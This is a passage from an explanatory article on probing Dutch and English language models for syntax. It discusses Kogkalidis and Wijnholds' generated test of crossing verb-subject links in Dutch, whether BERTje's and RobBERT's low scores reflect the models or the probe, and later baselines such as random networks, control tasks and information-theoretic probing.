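| 2 | B4 | de student de eend de oefeningen | leren eten | de student – leren |
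| 3 | B4 | de hond de student de eend de oefeningen | helpen leren eten | de hond – helpen |
| 4 | B1 | "de docent ziet", then the nouns | then the verbs | none |

Rule B3 starts from a transitive verb, so it adds a subject and an object. With an intransitive verb, such as "slapen" (sleep), the derivation would start from B2, with the pair (de eend, slapen). Each use of B4 then puts a noun and its verb at the front of their respective strings, so every new link crosses all the earlier subject links.

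The crossing depends entirely on where B4 puts the new verb. If the rule ended in "u y" instead of "y u", it would add each verb at the back of the cluster, producing "eten leren helpen", the nested order of German. Clark's grammar for Swiss German has separate rules of the same form as B4 for accusative nouns and their verbs and for dative nouns and their verbs. Dutch nouns don't have this case marking, so one rule is enough.

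The direct object makes the test stricter. Here is how the three pairing rules from the previous section (nearest noun, nested and crossing) would do on this sentence, leaving aside the opening "de docent ziet":

| Verb | Correct subject | Nearest noun | Nested pairing | Crossing pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helpen | de hond | de oefeningen | de oefeningen | de hond |
| leren | de student | de oefeningen | de eend | de student |
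| eten | de eend | de oefeningen | de student | de eend |

The nearest-noun rule and nested pairing both score zero, whereas each got one match right by chance with three nouns and three verbs. But the crossing rule, which a probe can follow just by counting nouns and verbs, is correct on every sentence the grammar can produce. Kogkalidis and Wijnholds addressed this problem through their choice of training data for the probe.

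### How the generator records subjects

The generator labels the sentences as it builds them, so nobody has to annotate them afterwards. Kogkalidis and Wijnholds marked some of the grammar's symbols as verbs and others as noun phrases. When a marked symbol occurs in a derivation, the generator follows its words to their final places in the sentence, even if they end up apart.

For verb raising, the rules determine the subjects, since B2, B3 and B4 each introduce a verb and its subject together. The opening "de docent ziet" is a fixed string with no marked symbols, so the probe is not tested on "ziet", whose subject stands right before it, and "docent" (teacher) is not a candidate subject. In the example, the probe chooses among four nouns for each of three verbs, so random guessing would get a quarter of them right.

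Control sentences require extra steps to link each verb to its subject, because the two can enter the derivation at different steps. For example, in the sentence where the teacher asks the dog to let the student do the exercises, the grammar first builds the innermost complement as the pair (de oefeningen te, doen). A second rule then adds everything else and puts "laten" between the two strings, which gives "de oefeningen te laten doen". This rule can link "vraagt" to the teacher and "laten" to the dog directly, because it introduces all four. But "doen" is already inside the complement, so the rule assigns the student as the subject of the whole complement, and the complement's own rule then assigns that subject to "doen".

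For this to work, the grammar must specify how each control verb behaves, so Kogkalidis and Wijnholds split the control verbs into a subject-control class and an object-control class, each with its own word list. Their drawing of this sentence's derivation puts "vraagt" in the subject-control class, which must be a slip, since their text gives it as an example of object control. The arrows from verbs to subjects in the drawing are correct.

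The control grammar also has optional adverbs. An adverb can follow the object, as in "de docent vraagt de student vandaag te studeren" (the teacher asks the student today to study), or it can open the sentence. Dutch main clauses keep the finite verb in second place, so an opening adverb moves the subject after the verb, as in "vandaag vraagt de docent de student te studeren". A probe then can't find the main verb's subject by taking the noun before the verb. But the main verb is still next to its subject, so control sentences contain an easy link that raising sentences lack. An average over all verbs in the control sentences will include this link.

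### From trees to sentences

Both grammars can apply their rules repeatedly, but long chains soon sound unnatural even when grammatical, so Kogkalidis and Wijnholds limited derivations to a depth of 4 for control verbs and 6 for verb raising. Within those limits, the program generated every possible derivation tree with the word slots still empty, 307 for control and 30 for raising.

Generating all the trees ensures that no structure within the limits is missing or over-represented. In a treebank, by contrast, simple clauses far outnumber complicated ones.

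The program then filled each tree with words in ten ways, drawing at random from a small lexicon that Kogkalidis and Wijnholds compiled semi-automatically and checked by hand. For example, the tree of the sentence about the duck also fits "de docent ziet de eend de hond de student de oefeningen leren helpen eten", in which the duck teaches the dog to help the student eat the exercises. The first verb after the nouns still goes with the first noun after "ziet", the second with the second, and the third with the third. In control sentences, the tree specifies the class of each control verb, so "beloven" never replaces "vragen" within a set of ten.

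This makes it possible to separate the effects of words from those of structure. If a probe gets some of the ten sentences right and others wrong, the difference must come from the words, because everything else is the same. If it fails on all ten, the structure is the more likely cause. However, the 300 raising sentences, ten for each of 30 trees, cover only 30 structures, so they are not 300 independent tests of syntax.

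Random words also make it harder to guess the subject from meaning. If a sentence describes a duck eating exercises, information about who usually does what will be of little help to a probe. Meaning may still help somewhat, because the direct object in the printed examples, where there is one, is always "de oefeningen" ("the exercises"), and exercises do not eat, teach or ask for anything. A probe could rule out that noun without any grammar and choose among the rest.

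*Structural Ambiguity and its Disambiguation in Language Model Based Parsers* (Wijnholds and Moortgat, 2023) describes a later Dutch test that controls meaning more tightly. The paper studies relative clauses such as "de dokter die de patiënt geneest", which can mean the doctor who cures the patient or the doctor whom the patient cures. Wijnholds and Moortgat used a dictionary to sort nouns into classes such as person, animal and object, then checked by hand whether each verb's subject and object could swap. They could not swap in 3,304 combinations, such as a man eating a sandwich. They could in 370, but one direction was much more likely, as with doctors curing patients. Both directions were plausible in the remaining 724, such as a tourist recognising a traveller. Scoring these groups separately shows how much a system depends on meaning. Kogkalidis and Wijnholds's grammars have only one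 class of noun phrase, so their trees do not allow the same comparison.

### The probe

Kogkalidis and Wijnholds tested two Dutch models, BERTje, which is based on BERT, and RobBERT, which is based on BERT's successor RoBERTa. Their probe receives the model's activations and the location of every noun phrase and verb in the sentence. For each verb, it selects one noun phrase as the subject, rather than building a tree as the structural probe does.

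The first step is to turn each phrase into a single vector. Write h_t for the activation vector of word piece t. For a noun phrase P, the probe gives each piece a weight and adds up the weighted vectors:

α_t = exp(a · h_t) / Σ_{s in P} exp(a · h_s)

n = Σ_{t in P} α_t h_t

The vector a, learned in training, determines which pieces count most, so the probe can, for example, give "hond" more weight than "de" in "de hond". The same calculation, with a separate learned vector, gives a vector v for each verb.

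Next, two learned matrices, Q for verbs and K for nouns, map these vectors into a space with fewer dimensions. The score for a verb i and a noun phrase j is the dot product of the mapped vectors, and a softmax turns the scores of all the noun phrases in the sentence into probabilities:

s_ij = (Q v_i) · (K n_j)

p(j | i) = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

Suppose the scores for "leren" are 1 for the dog, 2 for the student, 0 for the duck and −1 for the exercises. The softmax gives probabilities of about 0.24, 0.64, 0.09 and 0.03, so the probe correctly selects the student.

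The probe is given the locations of the phrases, so its only task is to pair verbs with nouns. It has little ability to work out the pairing itself, because it scores each verb and noun using only the activations of those two phrases. The other nouns matter only when the softmax compares the finished scores, so the probe cannot, for instance, count the nouns in the sentence. It can follow a counting rule only if the activations already contain something like "second noun" and "second verb", which is possible, since models need to keep track of word order.

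The probe selects a subject for each verb separately, so it can select the same noun for two verbs. Control sentences require this, because in "de student belooft de docent te studeren" the student is the subject of both verbs. In raising sentences, every tested verb has a different subject, but the probe cannot rule out nouns it has already selected. A slightly different probe that could do so might avoid some of the errors on these sentences.

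### Training on ordinary Dutch

Kogkalidis and Wijnholds decided against the simplest way to train the probe, which was to generate more sentences and split them into training and test sets. Their reason was that the grammars have few rules and the same patterns recur constantly. They assumed that the activations keep at least some information about the relative positions of words, so a probe trained on raising sentences could learn the counting rule, and testing it on sentences with new words would not reveal this.

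The Dutch test suite uses Lassy-Small, a collection of written Dutch with hand-checked annotations. These annotations are graphs in which a word can have more than one governing word, which is essential for control verbs such as "belooft" ("promises"). An ordinary dependency tree would link "de student" ("the student") to "belooft" and leave "studeren" ("study") without a subject, whereas Lassy-Small marks the student as the subject of both verbs.

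Kogkalidis and Wijnholds started with about 65,000 sentences and kept the roughly 12,000 that have at least two different subjects and no more than 30 words. In a sentence with only one subject, the probe could often succeed without connecting particular verbs to particular nouns. They trained on 10,000 of the selected sentences and used the other 2,000 to choose the version of each probe that selected the correct subject for the largest share of verbs. They trained three probes per model from different random starting values to check that the results did not depend on those values. Accuracy on the 2,000 sentences levelled off after about 80 passes through the training data.

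The counting rule does not help a probe on real text as it would on the generated sentences, because ordinary Dutch sentences put subjects before and after their verbs, with objects, adverbs and whole clauses in between. A probe trained on real text therefore needs a rule that works across many arrangements. Sentence length should not be a problem when that probe is tested on the generated sentences, since the example with the duck has only 14 words and each further use of B4 adds three.

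This choice gives the probe little practice on the structures it will face in the test. Deep nesting is rare in real text, so few of the 10,000 training sentences are likely to have four noun phrases in a row followed by three verbs. If a model represents the pairing in such clusters differently from the pairing in simple clauses, the probe would learn only the form that works for simple clauses and fail on the clusters. Failure is therefore hard to interpret when the probe is trained on ordinary text. Training on generated sentences has the opposite problem of making success hard to interpret.

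Wijnholds and Moortgat later combined the two kinds of data, training two parsers on Lassy-Small and then on 2,640 generated examples. The training and test sets used different verbs so that the parsers could not rely on memorised ones. In the first stage, they also put between 5 and 80 filler tokens, which the model ignores, in front of each sentence. Their test added a sentence before the relative clause, which moved the clause to positions where the parsers would not otherwise have seen such material. Filler stops a system from relying on absolute positions, such as "the fourth word". It would not have made generated training data safe for the Dutch suite, because shifting a whole sentence does not change the order of its nouns and verbs.

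## What the Dutch results show, and whether the model or the probe failed

In ordinary Dutch text, the probe nearly always found the right subject. In the generated sentences, it was wrong more often than it was right. Kogkalidis and Wijnholds report these accuracies, as percentages of verbs:

| Test sentences | BERTje | RobBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text (Lassy-Small) | 97.6 | 92.5 |
| Control verbs | 48.0 | 40.6 |
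| Verb raising | 43.1 | 29.2 |

They conclude that the models "fail in the implicit acquisition of the dependencies examined", meaning that training on large amounts of Dutch did not teach BERTje or RobBERT who does what in these constructions. The scores are low enough to show that something failed. But a probe's score also depends on the probe and its training data, so low scores alone don't show that the fault lies with the models.

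### What guessing and simple habits would score

The probe picks one noun phrase for each verb, so random guessing gets 50 per cent right with two noun phrases in the sentence, 33 per cent with three and 25 per cent with four. An average over sentences with different numbers of noun phrases mixes these chance levels, so Kogkalidis and Wijnholds also compare the scores with chance for each number of nouns. They write that RobBERT scores below chance on raising sentences with three nouns, but according to their figures it scores above chance.

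The control scores are worse than they look, because every control sentence has one verb whose subject is easy to find. For example, there are three verbs and four candidate nouns in "de docent vraagt de hond de student de oefeningen te laten doen", where the teacher asks the dog to let the student do the exercises. Suppose a probe always links "vraagt" to "docent", the noun right before it, and guesses for the other two verbs. It would average (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3, or 50 per cent. On the short sentence "de student vraagt de docent te studeren" (the student asks the teacher to study), the same strategy would average 75 per cent. BERTje's 48 per cent is therefore no better than the expected score of a probe that finds the main verb's subject and guesses the rest. BERTje's higher score on control than on raising also doesn't show that it handles control better, since raising sentences have no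 such easy verb.

For verb raising, the scores for the separate grammar rules are the most revealing. Rule B2 produces verb clusters that end in an intransitive verb, as in "de docent ziet de hond de eend helpen slapen" (the teacher sees the dog help the duck sleep). The subject of "slapen" is the duck, the last noun before the cluster. RobBERT got 89.1 per cent of the B2 verbs right, compared with 29.2 per cent of raising verbs overall.

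The other verbs in the raising sentences all have their subjects further back. If the cluster ends in a transitive verb (rule B3), the direct object stands between that verb and its subject. Verbs higher up in the cluster (rule B4) have at least one other noun between them and their subjects. A probe that always chose the nearest noun would therefore get every B2 verb right and every other verb wrong, and RobBERT's scores are fairly close to that pattern. If, for illustration, one raising verb in six came from B2, RobBERT would have to average about 17 per cent on the other five to score 29.2 overall. Guessing would do better than that, even with five nouns to choose from, so RobBERT's errors aren't random. The obvious explanation is that the probe favours the nearest noun.

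Kogkalidis and Wijnholds also measured consistency, the degree to which the probe makes the same choice when different words fill the same derivation tree. A probe that followed any fixed rule of position, right or wrong, would score 100 per cent. They report 68.4 and 63 per cent. The nearest-noun habit is therefore only a tendency, and changing the nouns and verbs often changes the answer even though the structure stays the same. This is especially worrying for verb raising, where the words should make no difference. The scores don't show whether the words interfere in the model's activations or in the probe's reading of them.

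### Training the models themselves

Perhaps models of this kind cannot represent these links at all. To check, Kogkalidis and Wijnholds trained the models' own weights, which a probing study normally keeps fixed. They used one training sentence per derivation tree (307 for control and 30 for raising) and tested on sentences with new words. BERTje's score rose to 92.4 per cent on control and 68.5 per cent on raising, and RobBERT's rose to 61.6 and 36.7 per cent.

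BERTje's score of 92.4 per cent rules out two explanations of the original failure. A network of BERTje's size and design can hold the information about control in a form the probe can read. The generator's labels must also be mostly right, because a model could hardly learn to predict faulty labels so well from one example per tree.

The check used the same trees as the training, so a good score shows only that the models can apply a known pattern to new words. For verb raising there are just 30 patterns, and a model could memorize them one by one without learning any general rule for clusters. Testing on longer clusters than those in training would have been more informative.

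The check also cannot show what information the models had before training. Training may have taught BERTje something new about control verbs, or it may have moved information BERTje already had to where the probe could find it. Either would raise the score. RobBERT's small gain on raising, from 29.2 to 36.7 per cent, might mean that it is worse at learning crossing links, but 30 sentences are very few, and the control set was ten times larger.

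### The case against the models

The best argument for Kogkalidis and Wijnholds' conclusion is how well their probe worked on ordinary text. "Subject of this verb" ought to be the same relation in a simple clause and in a verb cluster. If BERTje represented it the same way everywhere, a probe that had learned to detect it from 10,000 varied sentences should have detected it in the clusters too. The probe is also simple, so it has little capacity to learn complicated rules that work only on its training data.

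This argument supports the limited conclusion that either the models have no general representation of subjects that covers both ordinary clauses and clusters, or they have one and the probe learned to read something else from ordinary text. The first possibility would be a finding about the models even if they handled clusters correctly by other means, because a grammatical rule is supposed to hold across constructions. But it is a weaker claim than that the models never learned who does what in a cluster.

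### The case against the probe

The probe may have learned something narrower than "the one who does the action". In most clauses, the subject performs the action, but the verb also agrees with it, and a pronoun in its place takes the subject form, such as "hij" (he) and not "hem" (him). A probe trained on ordinary text can succeed by detecting any one of these properties.

In a raising sentence, the noun that is understood as a verb's subject doesn't have a subject's form or agree with the verb. *BLiMP-NL* (Suijkerbuijk, Prins and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of Dutch test sentences, includes "Mara weet dat de professor haar de diersoort zag onderzoeken" (Mara knows that the professor saw her investigate the species). The woman does the investigating, but "haar" (her) is an object pronoun, and the infinitive "onderzoeken" (investigate) does not agree with anything. The dog, the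 student and the duck in the Dutch suite are likewise understood subjects of infinitives, and each would be "hem" (him) or "haar" as a pronoun. The only ordinary subject in the suite's sentence is the teacher in "de docent ziet" (the teacher sees), who is not among the probe's candidates.

If the probe mostly learned to find the noun that a finite verb agrees with, none of the candidates in a raising sentence fits, but the softmax still gives one of them the highest probability. The probe would then have to rely on weaker cues, plausibly nearness. That would explain RobBERT's 89.1 per cent on B2 without assuming anything about whether RobBERT encodes who does what.

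Object control has the same problem. When the student asks the teacher to study, the teacher is the one who will study but is the object of "vraagt" (asks). With "belooft" (promises), the student is both an ordinary subject and the one who will study. The explanation is therefore testable, because a probe that had learned the narrower property should do better on subject control than on object control. Lassy-Small marks the understood subjects of infinitives, so the probe's training data will have included some of these cases. They are probably far outnumbered by the subjects of finite verbs, and a probe can reach 97.6 per cent while getting many rare cases wrong.

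The probe may also have missed the pairing because the models store it differently in clusters than in simple clauses. The probe's two matrices keep only the directions in the activation space that helped on ordinary text, so they could leave out those that encode the pairing in clusters. Tests on nonsense words also leave it unclear whether the model or the probe failed, because a probe can fail on such words if it wasn't trained on them.

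### Whether the sentences are too hard

The test sentences could also be at fault. Four noun phrases followed by three infinitives are a lot to keep track of, and the Dutch suite has no human scores for comparison. The closest substitute is *Revisiting processing complexity of nested and cross-serial dependencies* (Yadav, Frank and colleagues, 2025), which tested native speakers of Dutch and German on clusters of two and three verbs. One of the Dutch sentences is "Timo heeft de atleet de marathon zien lopen" (Timo saw the athlete run the marathon). After each sentence, participants chose the true statement from four options, such as "the athlete ran the marathon" and "the athlete saw Timo". Guessing would score 25 per cent on this task, which is much the same as the probe's.

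In one experiment, participants could look at the sentence for as long as they liked. The regression results imply that a typical Dutch speaker chose correctly about 94 per cent of the time for two-verb clusters and 86 per cent for three. In another, the words appeared one at a time at a fixed pace, and accuracy was about 91 per cent for two verbs but 65 per cent for three. Accuracy was about 82 per cent for versions of the three-verb sentences without a cluster, such as "the binoculars helped Timo to see that the athlete ran the marathon".

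The first experiment is the fairer comparison, because BERTje and RobBERT also process the whole sentence at once. Dutch speakers can evidently handle the construction, so the suite tests something people know. But they make mistakes with three verbs even when the sentences make sense, and they would presumably make more with nonsensical sentences, such as ones about ducks eating exercises. A score of 100 per cent is therefore the wrong standard for the deeper sentences in the suite.

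Yadav and colleagues also found that speakers rated the German clusters as harder than the Dutch ones when each was compared with its paraphrase. This agrees with a well-known 1986 experiment by Emmon Bach and colleagues. A likely reason is distance, since the longest link in a three-verb sentence spans six words in German and four in Dutch. So crossing itself does not seem to be the main difficulty for people.

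The human study also includes a paraphrase of every sentence, with the same people and actions but no cluster. The Dutch suite has no such paraphrases, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 97.6 to 43.1 per cent comes from crossing links and how much from the number of nouns, the bare infinitives or the strange content. If BERTje scored 90 per cent on sentences like "the teacher sees that the dog helps the student", that would suggest the cluster caused the drop, whereas a score of 50 would suggest that crossing links had little to do with it.

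### How to separate the two explanations

The most direct experiment would keep the model fixed and train the probe on ordinary text plus some generated sentences, including two-verb clusters and half of the control verbs, to give it a fair chance to learn. It would then test the probe on longer clusters and the other half of the control verbs. Memorising how "beloven" (promise) behaves would not help the probe with a control verb that was missing from its training data. To succeed on those verbs, the probe would have to find something in the activations that subject-control verbs share and object-control verbs lack.

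For verb raising, the counting rule remains a danger, since "first noun with first verb" also works in longer clusters. The usual remedy is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model with random weights. Such a copy has never learned any Dutch, but its activations still contain the identity and position of every word. The possible results for verb raising are as follows:

| Probe on the trained model | Probe on the untrained copy | What follows |
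|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The model had the information and the original probe missed it |
| High | High | The probe can work out the answer from word positions, so the test is uninformative |
| Low | Low | The model probably lacks the information, or holds it in a form too complicated for this probe |

The last row can never be fully conclusive, because someone can always propose a more powerful probe. But repeated failure after suitable training would be much stronger evidence against BERTje than failure after training on ordinary text alone.

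Wijnholds and Moortgat came close to this experiment in their 2023 study of relative clauses. Each of their two parsers consists of a language model and further layers that turn its activations into a grammatical analysis. The parsers were first trained on Lassy-Small, where the noun described by a relative clause is the clause's subject 306 times and its object only 32 times, and they learned this imbalance. In ambiguous clauses such as "de toerist die de reiziger herkent", where either the tourist or the traveller may do the recognising, they treated the described noun as the subject more than nine times in ten.

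The researchers then added a sentence before the clause to settle its meaning, such as one stating that the traveller recognises the tourist. This hardly helped, so they trained the parsers further on examples with such sentences, keeping the language model fixed in this second stage. If the language model already encoded who did what, this gave the retrained layers a chance to learn to extract that information.

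The results for the better of the two parsers support different conclusions for different clauses. In clauses where only one reading makes sense, as when a man eats a sandwich, average accuracy over the two word orders rose from 84 to 91 per cent. The language model had not changed, so part of the earlier failure must have been due to the layers that read it.

In clauses like the one about the tourist, both readings are plausible and only the preceding sentence decides between them. The test paired each clause with two preceding sentences that called for opposite readings, so a parser that ignored the preceding sentence could average at most 50 per cent. The parser averaged about 51 per cent before retraining and 54 to 55 per cent after it. Retraining made the parser less biased towards subjects, but the parser still made almost no use of the preceding sentence. Here the evidence points more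 towards the language model than the probe as the source of the failure, although 2,640 training examples may have been too few for the layers to learn from.

Wijnholds and Moortgat also tried training the language model along with the parser. This gave the highest accuracy on the relative clauses, but they suspected that the language model had quickly picked up cues from word position. To see whether the parsers had improved in general, they retested them on ordinary Lassy-Small text. The second parser, which labels each word with its place in the dependency tree, had found 88.4 per cent of the correct links before the extra training. This fell to 87.4 per cent when only the parser's own layers were retrained and to 80.4 per cent when the language model was trained too. The better parser had assigned 93 per cent of words the right category before the extra training, and assigned about 73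 per cent correctly after either kind.

These figures are a reason to be cautious about the 92.4 per cent that BERTje reached on control sentences. When a model's weights can change, it can easily score high on sentences built from a few patterns, and it may get worse at ordinary Dutch as a result.

### Later tests of crossing links

BERTje has 109 million parameters and the original RobBERT has 117 million, so both are tiny by current standards. Researchers have since studied larger Dutch models and crossing links in artificial languages, but mostly to answer different questions.

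The broadest Dutch test is BLiMP-NL, the collection that contains the sentence about Mara and the professor. It has 8,400 pairs of sentences in 84 sets, each testing one point of grammar. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. The test uses no probe, so a failure can't come from a faulty probe. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues tested 12 neural models, including BERTje, RobBERT and Dutch versions of larger models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. BERTje was among the best overall, and the larger models had no advantage.

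Only one of the 84 sets is about crossing dependencies. In its example, the model has to prefer "Oscar heeft de atleet de marathon zien lopen afgelopen weekend" (Oscar saw the athlete run the marathon last weekend) to the same sentence with "lopen zien". Almost all the models handled this set perfectly, and Suijkerbuijk and colleagues recommend leaving it out of comparisons between models because it is too easy.

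This result is consistent with the low scores on the Dutch suite. The ungrammatical sentence has the verbs in the German order, so the models have learned that Dutch orders them differently. For this, they only need to have learned that "zien" comes before the infinitive that depends on it, which is a fact about two neighbouring words. Several other sets with verb clusters, such as "gaan zwemmen" (go swimming) against "zwemmen gaan", also test the order of the verbs. A model could pass all of these sets without connecting any noun to a verb, and so without identifying whether Oscar or the athlete ran the marathon.

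Artificial languages make it possible to study crossing links without the complications of Dutch. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) trained models the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, first on long strings of brackets and then on Wikipedia text in English, Japanese or Basque. In one version, the brackets were always properly nested. In another, every bracket still had a partner, but the pairs could cross. They gave both versions the same spread of distances between partners, so that distance could not explain any difference in the results.

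Models that started with crossing brackets later predicted all three languages better than models that started with nested ones. Even mixing 1 per cent of crossing material into the nested strings helped. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky conclude that experience with links that no context-free grammar can describe prepares a model well for learning a language.

Training on crossing brackets does not seem to give models a special readiness for crossing syntax like that of Dutch. One reason for doubt is that the brackets can close in any order, whereas a Dutch cluster allows only one way of pairing nouns with verbs. Also, if the benefit came from practice with crossing links, it should be largest for languages that have many of them. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested this prediction across a range of languages, using models with 154 million parameters and a similar bracket language.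 It found no stable correlation between the gains and each language's share of crossing dependencies, although the researchers had expected one.

El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) come closer to the Dutch construction in *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages*. They built 32 artificial languages that differ in word order but all contain verb clusters with crossing links. The nouns carry case markers, and different verbs require different cases, as in Swiss German. Pairing nouns and verbs correctly should therefore help a model predict the words, which is not generally true in Dutch.

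The models trained on sentences of three to eight words, including crossing clauses with three nouns and two verbs. The test included longer sentences, including crossing clauses with four nouns and three verbs and others with relative clauses inside them. Some models had an added stack, a form of memory in which the item stored last comes out first. Stacks are well suited to nested links, and in theory some kinds of stack can also handle certain crossing links.

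El-Naggar and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of words a model's prediction is spread over at each step, so lower is better. The transformer without a stack had an average perplexity of 33 on new sentences as short as those in training and 287 on crossing clauses with a relative clause added. Adding a stack made the transformer slightly worse overall. The best model was a simple recurrent network, a much older type, with the simpler of the two kinds of stack. The researchers conclude that stack-based models handle crossing links poorly.

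However, their figures do not show that crossing makes the sentences hard. On a general set of sentences with 10 to 20 words, only some of which contain crossing links, the transformer's perplexity was 289, almost exactly the same as on the crossing sentences. Length alone might explain the rise. Like the Dutch suite, the study lacks a comparison in which only the crossing changes, in this case a matching set of nested sentences. The models are also more than 500 times smaller than BERTje, and perplexity does not show which noun a model has linked to which verb.

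There appears to be no published test of current large language models on who does what in Dutch verb clusters. The scores of BERTje and RobBERT don't show how current models would do, since those are much larger and more capable. One could test a current model without a probe by giving it a sentence from the Dutch suite and asking who teaches whom. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues found that the chat models they tried gave unreliable answers to questions about grammaticality, so the test should also include the paraphrases without clusters. If a model answers correctly for the paraphrase but not for the cluster, its error comes from the syntax and not from the way the question was asked.

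## Memorised words in the Penn Treebank and the English Web Treebank

On English treebanks, probes on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about any language, often do almost as well as probes on trained models. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found this with LSTMs, a type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. They trained probes to predict which of the Penn Treebank's 45 parts of speech each word belongs to. The probe on the best trained language model reached 97.0 per cent accuracy, and the probe on an untrained LSTM reached 93.8 per cent.

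Much of either score requires no knowledge of the rest of the sentence, because a rule that gives each word its most frequent label from the training data gets 89.9 per cent right. Zhang and Bowman also tried a harder task with 1,327 labels, which describe how each word combines with the words around it. The most-frequent-label rule reached 71.6 per cent, the untrained LSTM 85.4 and the best trained model 93.1. The untrained LSTM therefore scored almost 14 points higher than a rule that uses only the word itself.

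Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that a random LSTM still mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours, which preserves information about which words were nearby. With enough labelled examples, a probe can memorise combinations of words and their labels. Two results support this. When the probes had only 1 per cent of the training sentences, part-of-speech accuracy on the untrained network fell from 93.8 to 74.5 per cent, below the 81.8 that the most-frequent-label rule reached with the same data, while the best trained model still reached 94.8. Zhang and Bowman also trained probes to name a neighbouring word, and every trained model did worse than the untrained ones. The trained models' advantage in grammar therefore can't come from retaining more information about neighbouring words.

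Random networks remain a common baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews to some extent from a fully randomised BERT, and argues that researchers should test any finding against such a network. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for meaningful features scored 0.801 on the recent model Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 on a randomly initialised copy, where guessing would score 0.5. The untrained copy's score is about three quarters of the trained model's, but its margin above chance is about a third as large.

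### Random labels for real words

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the trained model but randomised the labels. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. If "dog" is labelled an adverb, it counts as an adverb wherever it occurs. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and having learned which label goes with it. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

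Suppose a test set has 100 words, of which 95 also occur in the training data. Ten of those 95 have an unusual part of speech in the test, such as "walk" used as a noun. One probe only memorises words, and another reads the part of speech from the activations but cannot tell which word it is looking at. Their scores might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
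|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises words | 86 | 96 | −10 |
| Reads parts of speech | 97 | 14 | 83 |

The memorising probe labels 85 of the familiar words correctly on the real task and all 95 on the control task. On each task, it also guesses one of the five new words correctly. The other probe has no information that helps it predict the control task's labels, so it always picks the most common one and is right 14 times.

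Real probes fall between these extremes. Hewitt and Liang tested several on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2 on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the second could have memorised nearly everything. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. Dropout, a popular way to limit probes by switching off random units during training, mostly did not improve selectivity.

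The control task for dependencies randomly assigns each word one of three rules: link the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with one hidden layer predicted the correct governing word with 92.3 per cent accuracy and the control task's arbitrary links with 93.0 per cent accuracy, so its selectivity was −0.7.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. With a linear probe, part-of-speech accuracy is 97.2% from ELMo's first layer, 96.6% from its second, and 96.3% from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. The second layer beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points, but the same probe scores much lower from it on the control task, 65.2% against 75.7%. Hewitt and Liang infer that the second layer makes word identity harder to use, so the probe must rely more on something ELMo learned. The inference is reasonable but indirect,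 because the control task measures how much a probe can memorise, not how much it did memorise for the real task.

Control tasks are now a standard check, and Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues applied them in *Holmes* to the probes in their benchmark. Barez and colleagues overstate what high selectivity shows when they write that it indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. A probe that links nearby words would also have high selectivity, because linking nearby words doesn't help it memorise random labels.

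A control task has to target the suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will help the model recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 with activations from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 with those from Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

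High accuracy on a control task can also come from the model's activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the usual classifier with a prompt and reached 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech labels. Judged by selectivity, this was the least trustworthy of the paper's probes, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Activations preserve word identity, which is most of what the task requires.

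### How much information, and how easy to extract

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether the activations encode grammar or the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call this a "false dichotomy". They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which the activations R reduce uncertainty about the label T:

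I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty in bits before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. An imperfect probe misses some of the information and so underestimates it. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of how people learn words.

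Two different sentences almost never produce identical activations, so in principle one could recover the sentence from BERT's activations. Under Pimentel and colleagues' definition, the activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The same reasoning applies to most random networks, which makes the scores of untrained models less puzzling. It also suggests that the amount of information is not what people want to know when they ask whether a model has learned grammar. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and recommend that researchers find a way to measure how easily the information can be extracted.

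They also compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore the surrounding sentence. BERT provided more information than fastText about parts of speech in only 5 of 11 languages. It provided more about dependency labels in all 11, but the largest gain was 12 per cent, in English. That figure understates BERT's advantage because it is a share of the initial uncertainty about the English labels, which was 4.48 bits. fastText reduced this to 1.00 bits and BERT to 0.45, so BERT left less than half as much uncertainty as fastText.

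Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure of ease. Imagine that a sender has the labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version, the sender transmits the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without compression. Both sides train the same probe on them, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length is

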